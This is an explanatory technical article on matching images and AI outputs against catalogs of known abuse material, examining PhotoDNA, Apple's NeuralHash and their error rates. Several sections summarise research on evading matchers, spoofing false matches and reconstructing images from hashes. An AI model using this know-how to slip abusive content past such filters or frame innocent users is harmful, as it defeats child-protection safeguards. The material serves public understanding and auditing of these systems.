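# Matching AI model outputs against catalogs of known harmful content, and how matchers are evaded

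## How matching against a catalog works

Catalog matching finds harmful material that somebody has already identified. An organisation keeps a catalog of items it has judged harmful, and software compares each new image, text or DNA sequence with the catalog and flags whatever is close enough. Online services have used the method on a large scale since about 2009, when Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, still the best-known system, to find copies of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). AI companies now run similar checks on their training data and on what passes through their services.

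The software measures how closely an item resembles a file that a person has already judged harmful. It does not assess whether the item itself is harmful. Most errors in this field occur when resemblance to the earlier file is a poor guide to whether the new item is harmful.

### Catalog, fingerprint, distance, threshold

Every matcher has the same four parts, and Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, fit them into one line. Take a catalog of images X₁ to X_N, a function h that turns an image into a short fingerprint, a distance d between fingerprints, and a threshold T. The matcher flags a new image X if, for at least one catalog entry Xᵢ,

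d(h(Xᵢ), h(X)) ≤ T.

The catalog usually holds fingerprints rather than the images themselves. Fingerprints take up less space and are faster to search, and with CSAM it may be illegal to keep the originals. But someone who holds only fingerprints can hardly check whether an entry belongs on the list, as the UK communications regulator Ofcom notes in its technical paper *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). No one knows how to convert a catalog from one fingerprint function to another, so changing functions can mean rebuilding the list from scratch. Fingerprints can also reveal some of what the original image showed. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024), Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues trained a model on modest hardware to reconstruct images from four well-known kinds of fingerprint, and it produced approximate portraits with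 identifiable hair and face shape.

The fingerprint function determines which files can count as close. A cryptographic hash is a short code that changes completely when any bit of the file changes, so it matches only exact copies, with a negligible error rate. Saving a photograph again at slightly lower quality is enough to lose the match.

A perceptual hash is a short code computed so that images that look alike get similar codes. In a simple example from Ofcom, the algorithm turns the picture grey, shrinks it, and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It averages the brightness of each square, then writes a 1 or a 0 depending on whether the square is above or below the overall average, which gives a 25-bit code. Mild compression or a small logo leaves most squares on the same side of the average, so most bits stay the same. The code records only the arrangement of light and dark, so two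 similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not, as Ofcom illustrates.

An embedding is a list of numbers from a neural network, arranged so that items with similar meaning lie close together. Two sentences that share almost no words can have nearby embeddings, which makes embeddings attractive for catching paraphrases. The drawback is that the network learns its notion of similarity in training, so nobody can read it as an explicit rule, as they can with the grid. A perceptual hash can also be computed from an embedding. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) describes how Apple's NeuralHash computes an embedding of a photograph, multiplies it by a matrix and rounds the result to 96 bits.

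### Measuring closeness

Codes made of bits are usually compared by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two codes differ. Suppose the catalog holds an image with the 8-bit code 10110100, and someone uploads a slightly cropped copy whose code is 10010110. The codes differ in the third and seventh positions, so the distance is 2. Hawkes and colleagues divide the distance by the length of the code, which gives 2/8 = 0.25 and allows comparisons between codes of different lengths.

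The matcher catches the copy with a threshold of 2 but misses it with a threshold of 1. A higher threshold also matches more codes other than the copy's. Of the 256 possible 8-bit codes, one is identical to the cataloged code, 8 are at distance 1, 28 at distance 2 and 56 at distance 3.

| Threshold | Codes that count as a match | Share of all 256 codes | The cropped copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4% | missed |
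| 1 | 9 | 3.5% | missed |
| 2 | 37 | 14.5% | caught |
| 3 | 93 | 36.3% | caught |

If unrelated pictures were spread evenly over the possible codes, about one in seven would match this single entry at the setting that catches the copy. Each additional catalog entry adds its own set of nearby codes that count as matches.

Real hashes are longer for this reason. NeuralHash has 96 bits and PhotoDNA has 1,152. The extra length prevents fewer collisions than the arithmetic suggests, because the hashes of real pictures are not spread evenly over the possible codes. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed celebrity portraits and found that many of NeuralHash's bits are more often one value than the other, or are correlated with each other. Hashes of faces therefore occupy a small part of the possible codes and collide much sooner than evenly spread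 hashes would.

Embeddings consist of ordinary numbers, so counting differing positions makes no sense for them. The common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which two lists of numbers point:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the lists' corresponding entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. It is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). Here a higher number means a closer match, so the matcher flags items at or above the threshold. Loosening a matcher means raising the distance it permits or lowering the similarity it requires.

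### Where to put the threshold

Altered copies of a picture lie at a range of distances from the original, and unrelated pictures lie at another range. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) compares the two ranges for several widely used hashes. In practice the ranges overlap, so no threshold separates all the copies from all the unrelated pictures. A threshold loose enough to catch heavily altered copies also catches some unrelated pictures (false matches), and one tight enough to exclude those pictures also excludes some real copies (missed matches). Ofcom knew of no perceptual hash that avoids both errors.

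Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran PhotoDNA on ordinary portraits at two thresholds that earlier research had recommended. The looser threshold missed fewer duplicates but produced many more false matches. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing* used even looser settings in a simulation of scanning on phones, and 1% of harmless images triggered a match. On a service that handles a billion images a day, that rate would produce ten million false flags.

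The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so no formula can settle it. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which went before the UK Parliament in June, leave it to the provider. They would have services that match intimate images shared without consent strike an "appropriate balance" between precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of true versions that the matcher catches). The provider would have to record how it struck the balance and review it at least every six months. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) adds that a service that favours recall will probably need people to check more of what it flags.

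### Why rare material makes for false flags

Even a very accurate matcher can raise more false flags than true ones. Suppose a service handles a billion items a day, and one in a million is harmful and in the catalog, which makes 1,000 items. A matcher that catches 90% of them raises 900 true flags. If it also wrongly flags one in a million of the almost one billion harmless items, it adds about 1,000 false flags. Reviewers then receive about 1,900 items a day, and more than half are harmless.

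False flags make up such a large share of the total because harmful items are rare. If they were ten times rarer, the same matcher would raise only 90 true flags a day, but still 1,000 false ones. Loosening the matcher does not help much. A setting that catches 95% of harmful items but makes ten times as many false matches would add 50 true flags a day and 9,000 false ones.

A real scan by Amazon produced a far higher share of false matches than the example. In 2025, the company scanned billions of items from the public web for known CSAM before training its models on them. According to Amazon's transparency report for the year, the scan flagged 1,098,047 items and human reviewers confirmed 4,376 of them, so 99.6% of the matches were false. Because the scan covered billions of items, there was still less than about one false match per thousand items, and a test on a few hundred pictures could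 easily have found none.

An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg, in a story that ran as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), that the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold". This is easy to defend for cleaning training data, because a developer loses little by discarding a million harmless images out of billions. But the threshold was poorly suited to accusing people of crimes, and Amazon also sent every flag to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports, before its reviewers had sorted them. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) wrote that it had since retracted 1,093,671 of the reports. On Amazon Photos, where the matcher checks customers' uploads, human reviewers verify the matches, and the service reported 21,437 images that year.

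### Accidents and attacks

Some false matches are natural collisions, in which two different items that nobody has manipulated get the same or similar codes. Ofcom shows two photographs from ImageNet, a public collection, that look nothing alike but have the same NeuralHash code.

Evasion means deliberately changing a cataloged item so that it no longer matches. Jain and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as an altered image that looks as close to the original as possible but whose distance from it exceeds the threshold T. They explain that this should work because a perceptual hash has to change gradually with the picture in order to find edited copies. A gradual change can therefore move an image just past the threshold while it still looks the same to a person. The operator can loosen the threshold, which produces more false matches. It can also add altered copies to the catalog,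 but this does little against an attacker who can keep producing different alterations.

In spoofing, someone makes a harmless item match the catalog, perhaps to get an innocent person reported or to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. Ofcom describes a variant in which the attacker tampers with an item before it enters the catalog, so that its fingerprint later matches an innocent picture the attacker has chosen. Such an entry could go unnoticed for a long time because catalogs of illegal material are so hard to inspect.

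The significance of an attack result depends on what the attacker had to know. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to send it queries. Researchers study white-box attacks to see how a system fares against the strongest attacker. Black-box attackers can differ widely in how much access they have. Jain and colleagues let theirs compute the hash of any number of images without knowing how the hash function works, whereas an ordinary uploader learns only that a post disappeared.

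The gap between those two attackers depends largely on where the matching runs. If it runs on the user's device, a determined person can extract the function and experiment in private. On a company's server, the function stays hidden and the operator may notice a suspicious series of attempts. Ofcom calls this a conundrum because secrecy protects a matcher against attack but also prevents the independent testing that would uncover its ordinary errors.

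### Where an AI service can match

A company that runs a generative model can compare items with a catalog at several points. It can scan the training data, as Amazon did and as Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic told Bloomberg they also do. NCMEC counted more than 12,000 reports in 2025 from companies other than Amazon that had found CSAM in training data. A company can also check the images that users upload for the model to edit or describe, as social networks already do with uploads. It can check prompts too, most simply with a list of blocked words, but NIST, in its 2024 report on synthetic content, considers such lists rigid and open to evasion through respellings and synonyms.

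The company can also check new outputs before the user receives them. Once someone has confirmed that a generated image is abusive, its hash can go into a shared catalog, and every platform that uses the catalog can block further copies.

A success rate measured at one of these points is weak evidence about the others. Scraped training data consists mostly of files that nobody altered to beat a filter, but an uploader may have altered a file for that purpose. A prompt is a description, and it may not resemble any cataloged item even when the picture it describes would.

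New outputs are the hardest to catch, because matching only finds versions of items already in the catalog. Removing every known abuse image from the training data would not prevent new ones, because, as NIST notes, a model can combine concepts it learned from separate images into a picture that none of them contained. Such a picture has no original in any catalog, so changing the match threshold does not solve the problem. It also does not count as a missed match, so a matcher with a missed-match rate of zero could let every such picture through. Companies therefore add classifiers, which judge whether an item belongs to a harmful category without needing a stored copy. Matching remains useful for outputs that copy or adapt something in the catalog, such as an edited upload, a passage the model memorised in training, a paraphrase of a stored text, or a copy of an earlier generated image.

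## PhotoDNA and the lists of known abuse images

PhotoDNA began with a problem that technology companies had called too hard to solve. In 2003 the US Attorney General, John Ashcroft, asked executives of the leading firms to propose a way to remove child sexual abuse images from their networks. Five years later they still had no solution, and Microsoft invited Hany Farid, an image-forensics researcher then at Dartmouth College, to one of the industry's yearly meetings. In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Farid (2019) attributed the delay to a lack of will.

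Farid did agree with the companies about the technology. They wanted software that could tell whether any picture showed a child, how old the child was and whether the scene was sexual, and nothing available at the time could do that. He told Fairbrother (2021), in *Safeguarding Podcast*, that he saw an easier task after hearing two facts from Ernie Allen, then head of NCMEC. NCMEC's examiners had already identified millions of abuse images by eye, and the same images kept turning up year after year. Software could look for only those images, while people would still decide which images showed abuse.

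This approach could not detect new images, but it achieved more than Farid had expected. People who trade abuse images tend to hold hundreds or thousands of them, he said, so one match with a known image can give police grounds for a warrant to search the rest. Any new images the police find can then go on the list.

Microsoft Research built the first version of PhotoDNA, and Farid developed it further. Microsoft donated it to NCMEC in December 2009 (Microsoft, 2009). Facebook adopted it in 2011 (Allen, *Facebook to Use Microsoft's PhotoDNA Technology to Combat Child Exploitation*, 2011), and Microsoft offered it to police forces for investigations the following year (Microsoft, 2012). Companies can license it for free. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel list Gmail, Twitter, Reddit and Discord among its users, and *Tackling Proliferation of Child Abuse Material with PhotoDNA* (Microsoft, 2013) adds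 Microsoft's own search engine, email and file storage. According to Farid, PhotoDNA produced more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports that NCMEC received in 2018.

### What goes on a list, and what follows a match

Nothing in PhotoDNA is specific to child abuse. Steinebach (2024) points out in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* that it would find copies of any pictures whose codes were in the catalog. An innocent picture added to the catalog by mistake will lead to false accusations, however good the codes are.

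NCMEC's first list included only images that showed an explicit sexual act and a child under 12, young enough that nobody could dispute the child's age. Human moderators had vetted each image three times. Farid's team tested the software with 12 entries. Farid said in 2021 that the list had since grown to 80,000, while people were producing new images faster than anyone could vet them. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection also vet images for listing.

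Platforms and hotlines also share entries. NCMEC hosts several of these exchanges, and according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*, they carry the codes of suspected material. Suspicion is a weaker standard than three rounds of vetting, and codes alone are hard to check. Analysts at Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn review items associated with the lists or check the quality of existing codes, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025).

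US law requires a platform that finds apparent CSAM to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, as Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) explains. Other steps vary by company. Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) describes the procedure for private Messenger and Instagram messages that involve users in the EU. Meta removes the picture, acts against the account, and generally keeps the material for a year. The sender can appeal. Human reviewers audit a daily sample of the matches, and an automatic alert notifies them of unusually large clusters. The matcher covers only messages without end-to-end encryption, because computing a picture's code requires access to the unencrypted picture.

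Meta sent more than 2 million CyberTipline reports from Facebook, Instagram and Threads in three months, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Over 486,000 of these concerned inappropriate contact with children, which image matching does not detect.

### What the code records

Microsoft has never published the full PhotoDNA algorithm. Steinebach pieced together a description from Farid's papers, a Microsoft presentation and other people's attempts to recreate it. The software converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels. It then covers the small image with 36 overlapping squares, in six rows of six, and measures how much the brightness rises and how much it falls within each square, both horizontally and vertically. This gives four numbers per square, each between 0 and 255. The resulting code has 144 numbers of 8 bits each, or 1,152 bits.

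PhotoDNA records how the brightness changes within each part of a picture, whereas Ofcom's five-by-five grid recorded how bright each part was. Making the whole picture slightly lighter therefore has little effect on PhotoDNA's code.

Researchers usually compare two of these codes by L2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to 144 dimensions:

L2(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₄₄ − y₁₄₄)²).

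If every number in one code differed from its counterpart by 12.5, the distance would be √(144 × 12.5²) = 150. A threshold of 150 therefore allows each number to differ by about 5% of its range. Microsoft does not disclose which distance measure or threshold it uses. The tests below use thresholds of 150 and 175, the ends of a range Steinebach recommended.

### Compression and cropping

Steinebach made ordinary edits to 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses and counted how many of the edited copies stayed within a given distance of their originals. The test did not include user uploads or AI model outputs.

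| Alteration | Matched at threshold 150 | Matched at threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Halving the size | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Slightest crop | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| Moderate crop | 16.5% | 56.0% |
| Largest crop tested | 0% | 0% |

Compression and resizing have little effect on matching because PhotoDNA shrinks every picture to a tiny grey square, which removes most of the changes they make. A crop shifts the picture's contents relative to the 36 squares, and PhotoDNA has no step to realign them. Even the largest crop in the test left most of the photograph intact.

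Match rates for cropped copies depend heavily on the pictures. Steinebach also tested COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Its photographs are somewhat larger, so the moderate crop removed a smaller share of each image, and 87% of 40,000 cropped copies still matched at a threshold of 150. He expected PhotoDNA to have trouble with mirrored and rotated copies too, because it lacks the same alignment step. Microsoft says a new matching library it announced in 2023 catches more of these copies.

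He found no false matches at either threshold. In the COCO test, he compared 600 randomly chosen photographs with the rest of a set of 160,000. The closest pair was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photograph. The next closest, at a distance of 221, were two shots from one series. He therefore called 150 to 175 a good compromise, but warned that a service checking billions of images against a larger catalog might need a stricter threshold.

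Steinebach did not test deliberate attacks. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) worked out a mathematical description of a function that gives the same codes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. They used it to achieve both evasion and spoofing at success rates close to 100%, because the code changes smoothly and predictably as the picture changes. They also used images' codes to recover their rough outlines, although Microsoft had said in 2013 that nobody could use a code to recreate an image.

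### A larger test, on faces

Comparing 600 photographs with 160,000 makes about 96 million comparisons, too few to reveal a rare error. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel made far more using CelebA, a public set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. They computed each photograph's PhotoDNA code with leaked software, which they treated as a black box, and measured the distance between every pair of codes. They had found at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates in the set, which a good matcher should match.

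At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA produced one false match between two different-looking photographs and missed 24.1% of the duplicates. At 175, it produced 32 false matches and missed 17.8% of the duplicates. The same test on photographs without people produced no false matches. The researchers notified Microsoft before publication and say the results are accurate for the version now in use.

A miss rate of 24.1% is far higher than Steinebach's figure of about 1% for compressed copies. Much of the gap may come from what the two studies counted as a copy. Steinebach made his copies from the originals. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted any two pictures that look nearly identical to a person, and their examples include identical images, the same image with a different filter, and two separate photographs of a person in a very close pose. PhotoDNA is meant to find versions of a cataloged photograph,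 and a second photograph taken a moment later is not a version of the first. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel give one total for all three kinds, so we can't tell how many true copies PhotoDNA missed. Some of the duplicates may also be cropped differently, and cropping is the edit PhotoDNA handles worst.

The false collisions are harder to explain away, and they seem to contradict the best-known claim about PhotoDNA.

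### Where "1 in 50 billion" comes from

The European Commission's 2025 report puts PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, "on the basis of testing". Its footnote leads to Farid's 2019 testimony, which gives the figure in a single sentence as an "expected error rate" and describes no test, data set or method behind it.

The one-in-50-billion figure predates the testimony. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008. The technology had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, wrongly flag no more than one image in 50 billion, correctly flag at least 99%, and neither extract nor share identifiable content. When Fairbrother suggested to Farid that such requirements were set up to fail, Farid agreed and said any one of them would have been impossible to meet at the time "and even today". He was talking about software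 that has to judge images nobody has seen before. Later in the same interview, he said PhotoDNA's codes were distinct to about one in 50 billion.

The same figure, 1 in 50 billion, was a target in 2008 and an expected rate in 2019, and the Commission's 2023 and 2025 reports presented it as a test result. Someone may have tested it, but none of these documents describes a test. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 50 billion, a tester would need about 150 billion trials without an error. Steinebach found an even lower figure, less than 1 in a trillion, attributed to an NCMEC study, and suspected that it mixed evaluation with mathematical assumptions.

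It is also unclear whether the 50 billion figure counts pictures or comparisons. With a catalog of millions of entries, the two counts would differ by a factor of millions.

### How long the code effectively is

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's analysis lets us work out both. They ask how long an ideal code, whose bits are random and independent, would have to be to produce as many false collisions as PhotoDNA, and they call this length n′.

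Two unrelated pictures get the same ideal code with probability 2^(−n′). A given picture therefore avoids one other picture with probability 1 − 2^(−n′), and it avoids all the others in a set of N pictures with probability (1 − 2^(−n′))^(N−1). If q is the number of pictures that collide with at least one other, then

q/N = 1 − (1 − 2^(−n′))^(N−1),

and solving for n′ gives

n′ = −log₂(1 − (1 − q/N)^(1/(N−1))).

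When collisions are rare, this is nearly log₂(N²/q). Without the duplicates, the set has N = 197,970 photographs. The one false collision at threshold 150 involves two of them, so n′ ≈ log₂(197,970²/2) ≈ 34.2 bits. The 32 collisions at threshold 175 involve 64 photographs, which gives 29.2 bits. On faces, the 1,152-bit code therefore tells unrelated pictures apart about as well as 34 ideal bits would at threshold 150, or 29 at threshold 175. Loosening the threshold from 150 to 175 loses five bits, and each lost bit doubles the number of false matches.

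Now suppose that someone uploads one innocent photograph of a face to a service whose catalog holds 10 million entries. At threshold 150 each comparison has a chance of 1 in 2^34.2, or about 1 in 20 billion, of producing a false match. The service makes 10 million comparisons, so the chance for the photograph is about

10⁷ / 2^34.2 ≈ 1 in 2,000.

A service that received a million such photographs a day would wrongly flag about 500 of them, or about 16,000 at threshold 175.

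Ten million is on the large side for a catalog. Steinebach cites figures ranging from 300,000 images to 29 million codes, though the larger figure combines different types of code for images and videos. The odds improve in proportion as the catalog gets smaller.

| | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| False collisions in the test | 1 | 32 |
| Effective length | 34.2 bits | 29.2 bits |
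| One face photo against 300,000 entries | 1 in 66,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
| One face photo against 10 million entries | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 62 |

The official figure of 1 in 50 billion is roughly consistent with the test if it is a rate per comparison, since the test found about 1 false match in 20 billion comparisons at the stricter threshold, which is the same order of magnitude. But the 2008 requirement is worded in terms of images, and Farid used the number that way in his testimony. He compared it with a classifier that was wrong about one picture in ten, and concluded that AI would have to improve by nine orders of magnitude to be as accurate. If each picture is compared with a catalog of 10 million entries, 1 in 50 billion understates the rate of false matches per picture by a factor of about 25 million.

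### How far to trust the estimate

The stricter estimate is based on a single pair of photographs, so it is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for one observed event is about 0.03 to 5.6 events, which turns "1 in 2,000" into a range from 1 in 350 to 1 in 78,000. If the true rate were 1 in 50 billion comparisons, a test of this size would still produce at least one false collision about a third of the time. The estimate for threshold 175 is much more reliable because it is based on 32 collisions, and even per comparison, that rate is about 80 times higher than 1 in 50 billion.

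The paper's headline rates are extrapolations for a set of 100 million photographs, of which 0.51% would be in a false collision at threshold 150 and 16.1% at 175. These rates count collisions between any two photographs in the set. A platform compares each user's photograph only with the catalog, so a photograph's chance of a false match grows with the size of the catalog, not with the number of uploads. The 16.1% rate would apply to a platform whose catalog held 100 million faces.

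The catalog would also have to resemble CelebA, which consists mostly of frontal portraits. Such pictures share a layout, with a bright oval in the middle and darker hair around it, so a code that records changes of brightness in fixed squares will give them similar numbers. Abuse images often contain faces too, but probably few are framed like publicity photographs. Photographs without people produced no false collisions, which suggests that the rate for a mixed stream of uploads would be lower than 1 in 2,000. Nobody outside the organisations that hold the images can say how much lower. The researchers asked for a way to test on real CSAM data but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper.

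### What the services report

The nearest substitute is figures from working services, which cover what users send. Microsoft told the European Commission that it processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM, about one in 370,000. If one in 2,000 of those items had falsely matched, its reviewers would have had to clear 4.8 million innocent items to find the 26,000. That seems unlikely, but Microsoft said it lacked the data to calculate an error rate.

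The official false-match rate of 1 in 50 billion items is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's numbers. At that rate, the 21 billion items it processed in 2023 and 2024 should have produced less than one false match, but the company reported reversing its initial decisions on 34 items. Some or all of these could have been bad catalog entries or reviewers' mistakes, which no hash function can prevent.

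In 2024, Meta acted on about 1.5 million matched images and videos in private messages involving EU users. The senders appealed about 76,900 of these decisions, and Meta restored about 1,800 items, or 0.12% of the total, down from 0.32% the year before. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider the 0.12% to be in line with their own estimates, but theirs are a share of all the pictures hashed, while Meta's figure is a share of the pictures it flagged. Meta did not tell the Commission how many pictures it scanned, and it does not name PhotoDNA as the matcher. Its rate also leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed, and users appealed only about one decision in twenty.

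Google's count avoids that last problem because it compares what the software flagged with what human reviewers confirmed. In 2024, the reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 items (0.5%) that Google's hash matching had flagged on the services the EU rules cover. The rejected share was 99.6% in Amazon's deliberately loose scan of the open web.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel think PhotoDNA might be manageable at a loose threshold of 150 if people check matches extensively and the appeal process works. If a reviewer looks at the picture before the company acts, a false match takes up a few seconds of the reviewer's time. A service that acts first and relies on appeals may lock the user out of the account, and everything stored in it, until someone reviews the picture.

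## NeuralHash, Apple's plan to match photos on phones

PhotoDNA usually runs on a company's servers, so the company has to be able to open every picture it checks. In August 2021 Apple proposed moving the comparison onto its customers' phones. An iPhone would check each photo against a list of known CSAM before uploading it to iCloud Photos, and nobody at Apple would see anything until about 30 photos in an account had matched. Apple never switched the system on, but within two weeks of the announcement outsiders had extracted the matching function, NeuralHash, and used it to make different pictures produce the same code.

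### From photo to human review

Apple does not hold abuse images, so it could not compute the list itself. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) explains that NCMEC and other child safety organisations would supply the codes. Apple later said it would use only codes submitted independently by at least two organisations under different governments. Apple would encrypt the list and send the same copy to every phone as part of the operating system.

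On the phone, NeuralHash would reduce each photo to an embedding and then to a 96-bit code. Its neural network is meant to give two versions of the same picture the same code. Apple did not train the network on CSAM.

The comparison had to hide the list from the phone and the customer's other photos from Apple. Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, describe how. Apple picks a secret number α. A function H turns each listed code x into a point on an elliptic curve, where multiplying by α is easy but recovering α from the result is infeasible. Every phone receives the points αH(x), along with a public point G and its multiple αG. For a photo with code y, the phone looks up the entry P at the position y would occupy if it were on the list. It then picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes

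Q = βH(y) + γG and S = βP + γαG.

The phone uses a key derived from S to encrypt a "safety voucher" containing a low-resolution copy of the photo, then sends Apple the voucher and Q. Apple computes αQ, which is βαH(y) + γαG. If y is on the list, then P = αH(y), so αQ equals S and Apple can derive the key. If y is not on the list, S is unrelated to αQ and Apple cannot decrypt the voucher. The phone cannot determine whether the photo matched, because it does not have α.

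A further layer of encryption would enforce the match threshold. Each matching voucher would give Apple one share of another key, and Apple would need more than the threshold number of shares to rebuild it. Fewer shares would reveal nothing about the key. Phones would also send some decoy vouchers so that Apple could not count an account's matches before the account crossed the threshold.

Once an account crossed the threshold, Apple's servers would check the low-resolution copies with a different perceptual hash, and employees would review any that still matched. If they saw CSAM, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC. The user could appeal.

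### One in one trillion

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in one trillion per year. If 1.5 billion people had accounts, that rate would mean about one wrongly flagged account every 670 years. For a single photo, Apple assumed a false-match rate of one in a million.

Apple explained the calculation in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021), published on 13 August, a week after the announcement (MacRumors, *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document*, 2021). Apple reported 3 false matches when it compared 100 million non-CSAM photographs with NCMEC's list, and none when it compared about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography. It then assumed a much worse false-match rate of one in a million and a photo library larger than any customer's, and calculated that it would have to require 30 matches.

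The arithmetic is the same as for repeated coin tosses. If a library holds n innocent photos, and each has an independent chance p of a false match, the chance of at least t false matches is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = t to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k photos from n. A customer with 100,000 photos, at one in a million, should expect 0.1 false matches.

| Matches required | Chance that this innocent account reaches them |
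|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 11 |
| 2 | 1 in 210 |
| 3 | 1 in 6,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 13 million |
| 8 | 1 in 4 trillion |
| 30 | about 1 in 10⁶² |

A threshold of eight matches would have been enough to meet Apple's target for this customer, a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrongly flagged. A threshold of 30 matches would meet the same target for a library of up to nearly 6 million photos.

The chance of wrongly flagging an account depends heavily on the size of its photo library. Before Apple published the threshold, Open Privacy's *Obfuscated Apples* guessed that it would be 10 matches and that a customer would store three or four photos a day. Under those assumptions, Apple's one-in-a-trillion chance of wrongly flagging an account was compatible with a false-match rate of about 1 in 2,900 photos. At that rate, a new parent storing 50 photos a day would have a 6% chance of crossing the threshold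 within a year. Apple addresses this objection by assuming an enormous library in its calculation.

Apple's tests do not show whether one in a million is a safe assumption for the false-match rate. Lewis points out in *Revisiting First Impressions* that Apple disclosed neither the length of the list nor what the 100 million photographs showed, and both affect the rate. The pornography test was also small. Finding no false matches in 500,000 pictures is compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 170,000, six times the rate Apple assumed. Pornographic pictures are also the innocent pictures a reviewer would find hardest to tell from CSAM.

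### Natural collisions, mostly between faces

A 96-bit code has 2^96 possible values. A set of N photos contains about N²/2 pairs, so if codes were evenly spread, the first accidental collision should come at around 2^48 photos, or 280 trillion. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran NeuralHash on the same 202,599 celebrity portraits they used for PhotoDNA, the first collision between two different-looking faces came after about 2^16 photos, or roughly 65,000. They also blurred the portraits, because people who make abuse images may blur faces to hide people's identities.

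| Photographs | False collisions | Photos before the first one | Near-duplicates with different codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 12 | 70,000 | 64.7% |
| Faces, light blur | 12 | 38,000 | 65.9% |
| Blur on the face only | 6 | 70,000 | 77.3% |
| Faces, medium blur | 126 | 6,200 | 57.9% |
| Faces, heavy blur | 270 | 3,100 | 47.3% |

An equally large set of photographs without people produced no false collisions. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions.

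Some bits in the NeuralHash codes for face photos are not equally likely to be 0 or 1, but this alone would lower the number of photos expected before the first collision only from 2^48 to 2^43.5. Correlations between bits account for most of the reduction. On unblurred faces, the 96 bits distinguish pictures about as well as 31 independent bits would.

Photographs without people can also collide, despite the zero reported for them. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (August 2021) reported two natural collisions among 1.43 million pictures from ImageNet. A nail had the same code as a ski, and a hatchet had the same code as a nematode. At that rate, two in about a trillion pairs, a set of 202,599 photographs would be expected to contain 0.04 collisions. Faces collided about 300 times as often.

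All these tests used public photographs and compared every picture with every other, whereas Apple would have compared each upload with a fixed list. If that list had 300,000 entries, all resembling the celebrity portraits, the chance of a false match for one portrait would be about 1 in 5,700. If the matches were independent, the required number of matches would still keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion for anyone with fewer than about 33,000 portraits.

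Apple's test suggests the real false-match rate was far lower. At 1 in 5,700, 100 million portraits would have produced about 17,500 false matches, but Apple found 3. Either its test set contained few portraits or the pictures behind NCMEC's list don't much resemble portraits. Because the test used the real list, it is better evidence of how often false matches against that list occur than any set of celebrity photographs, but outside researchers couldn't check it.

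### Did the codes have to be identical?

NeuralHash missed 64.7% of the near-duplicate portraits by giving them different codes (the counts printed in the paper give 66%), while PhotoDNA missed 24.1% at its stricter threshold. As with PhotoDNA, some of these pairs are separate photographs taken moments apart, which a matcher need not catch.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted only identical codes as matches. They write that Apple's design also accepted close codes, so it would have missed fewer copies and made more false matches. Apple's published protocol seems inconsistent with this. Its function H maps codes that differ by even one bit to unrelated points, so a voucher opens only if the photo's code is identical to one on the list. Apple also wrote that a slightly cropped or resized picture "has the same hash" as its original.

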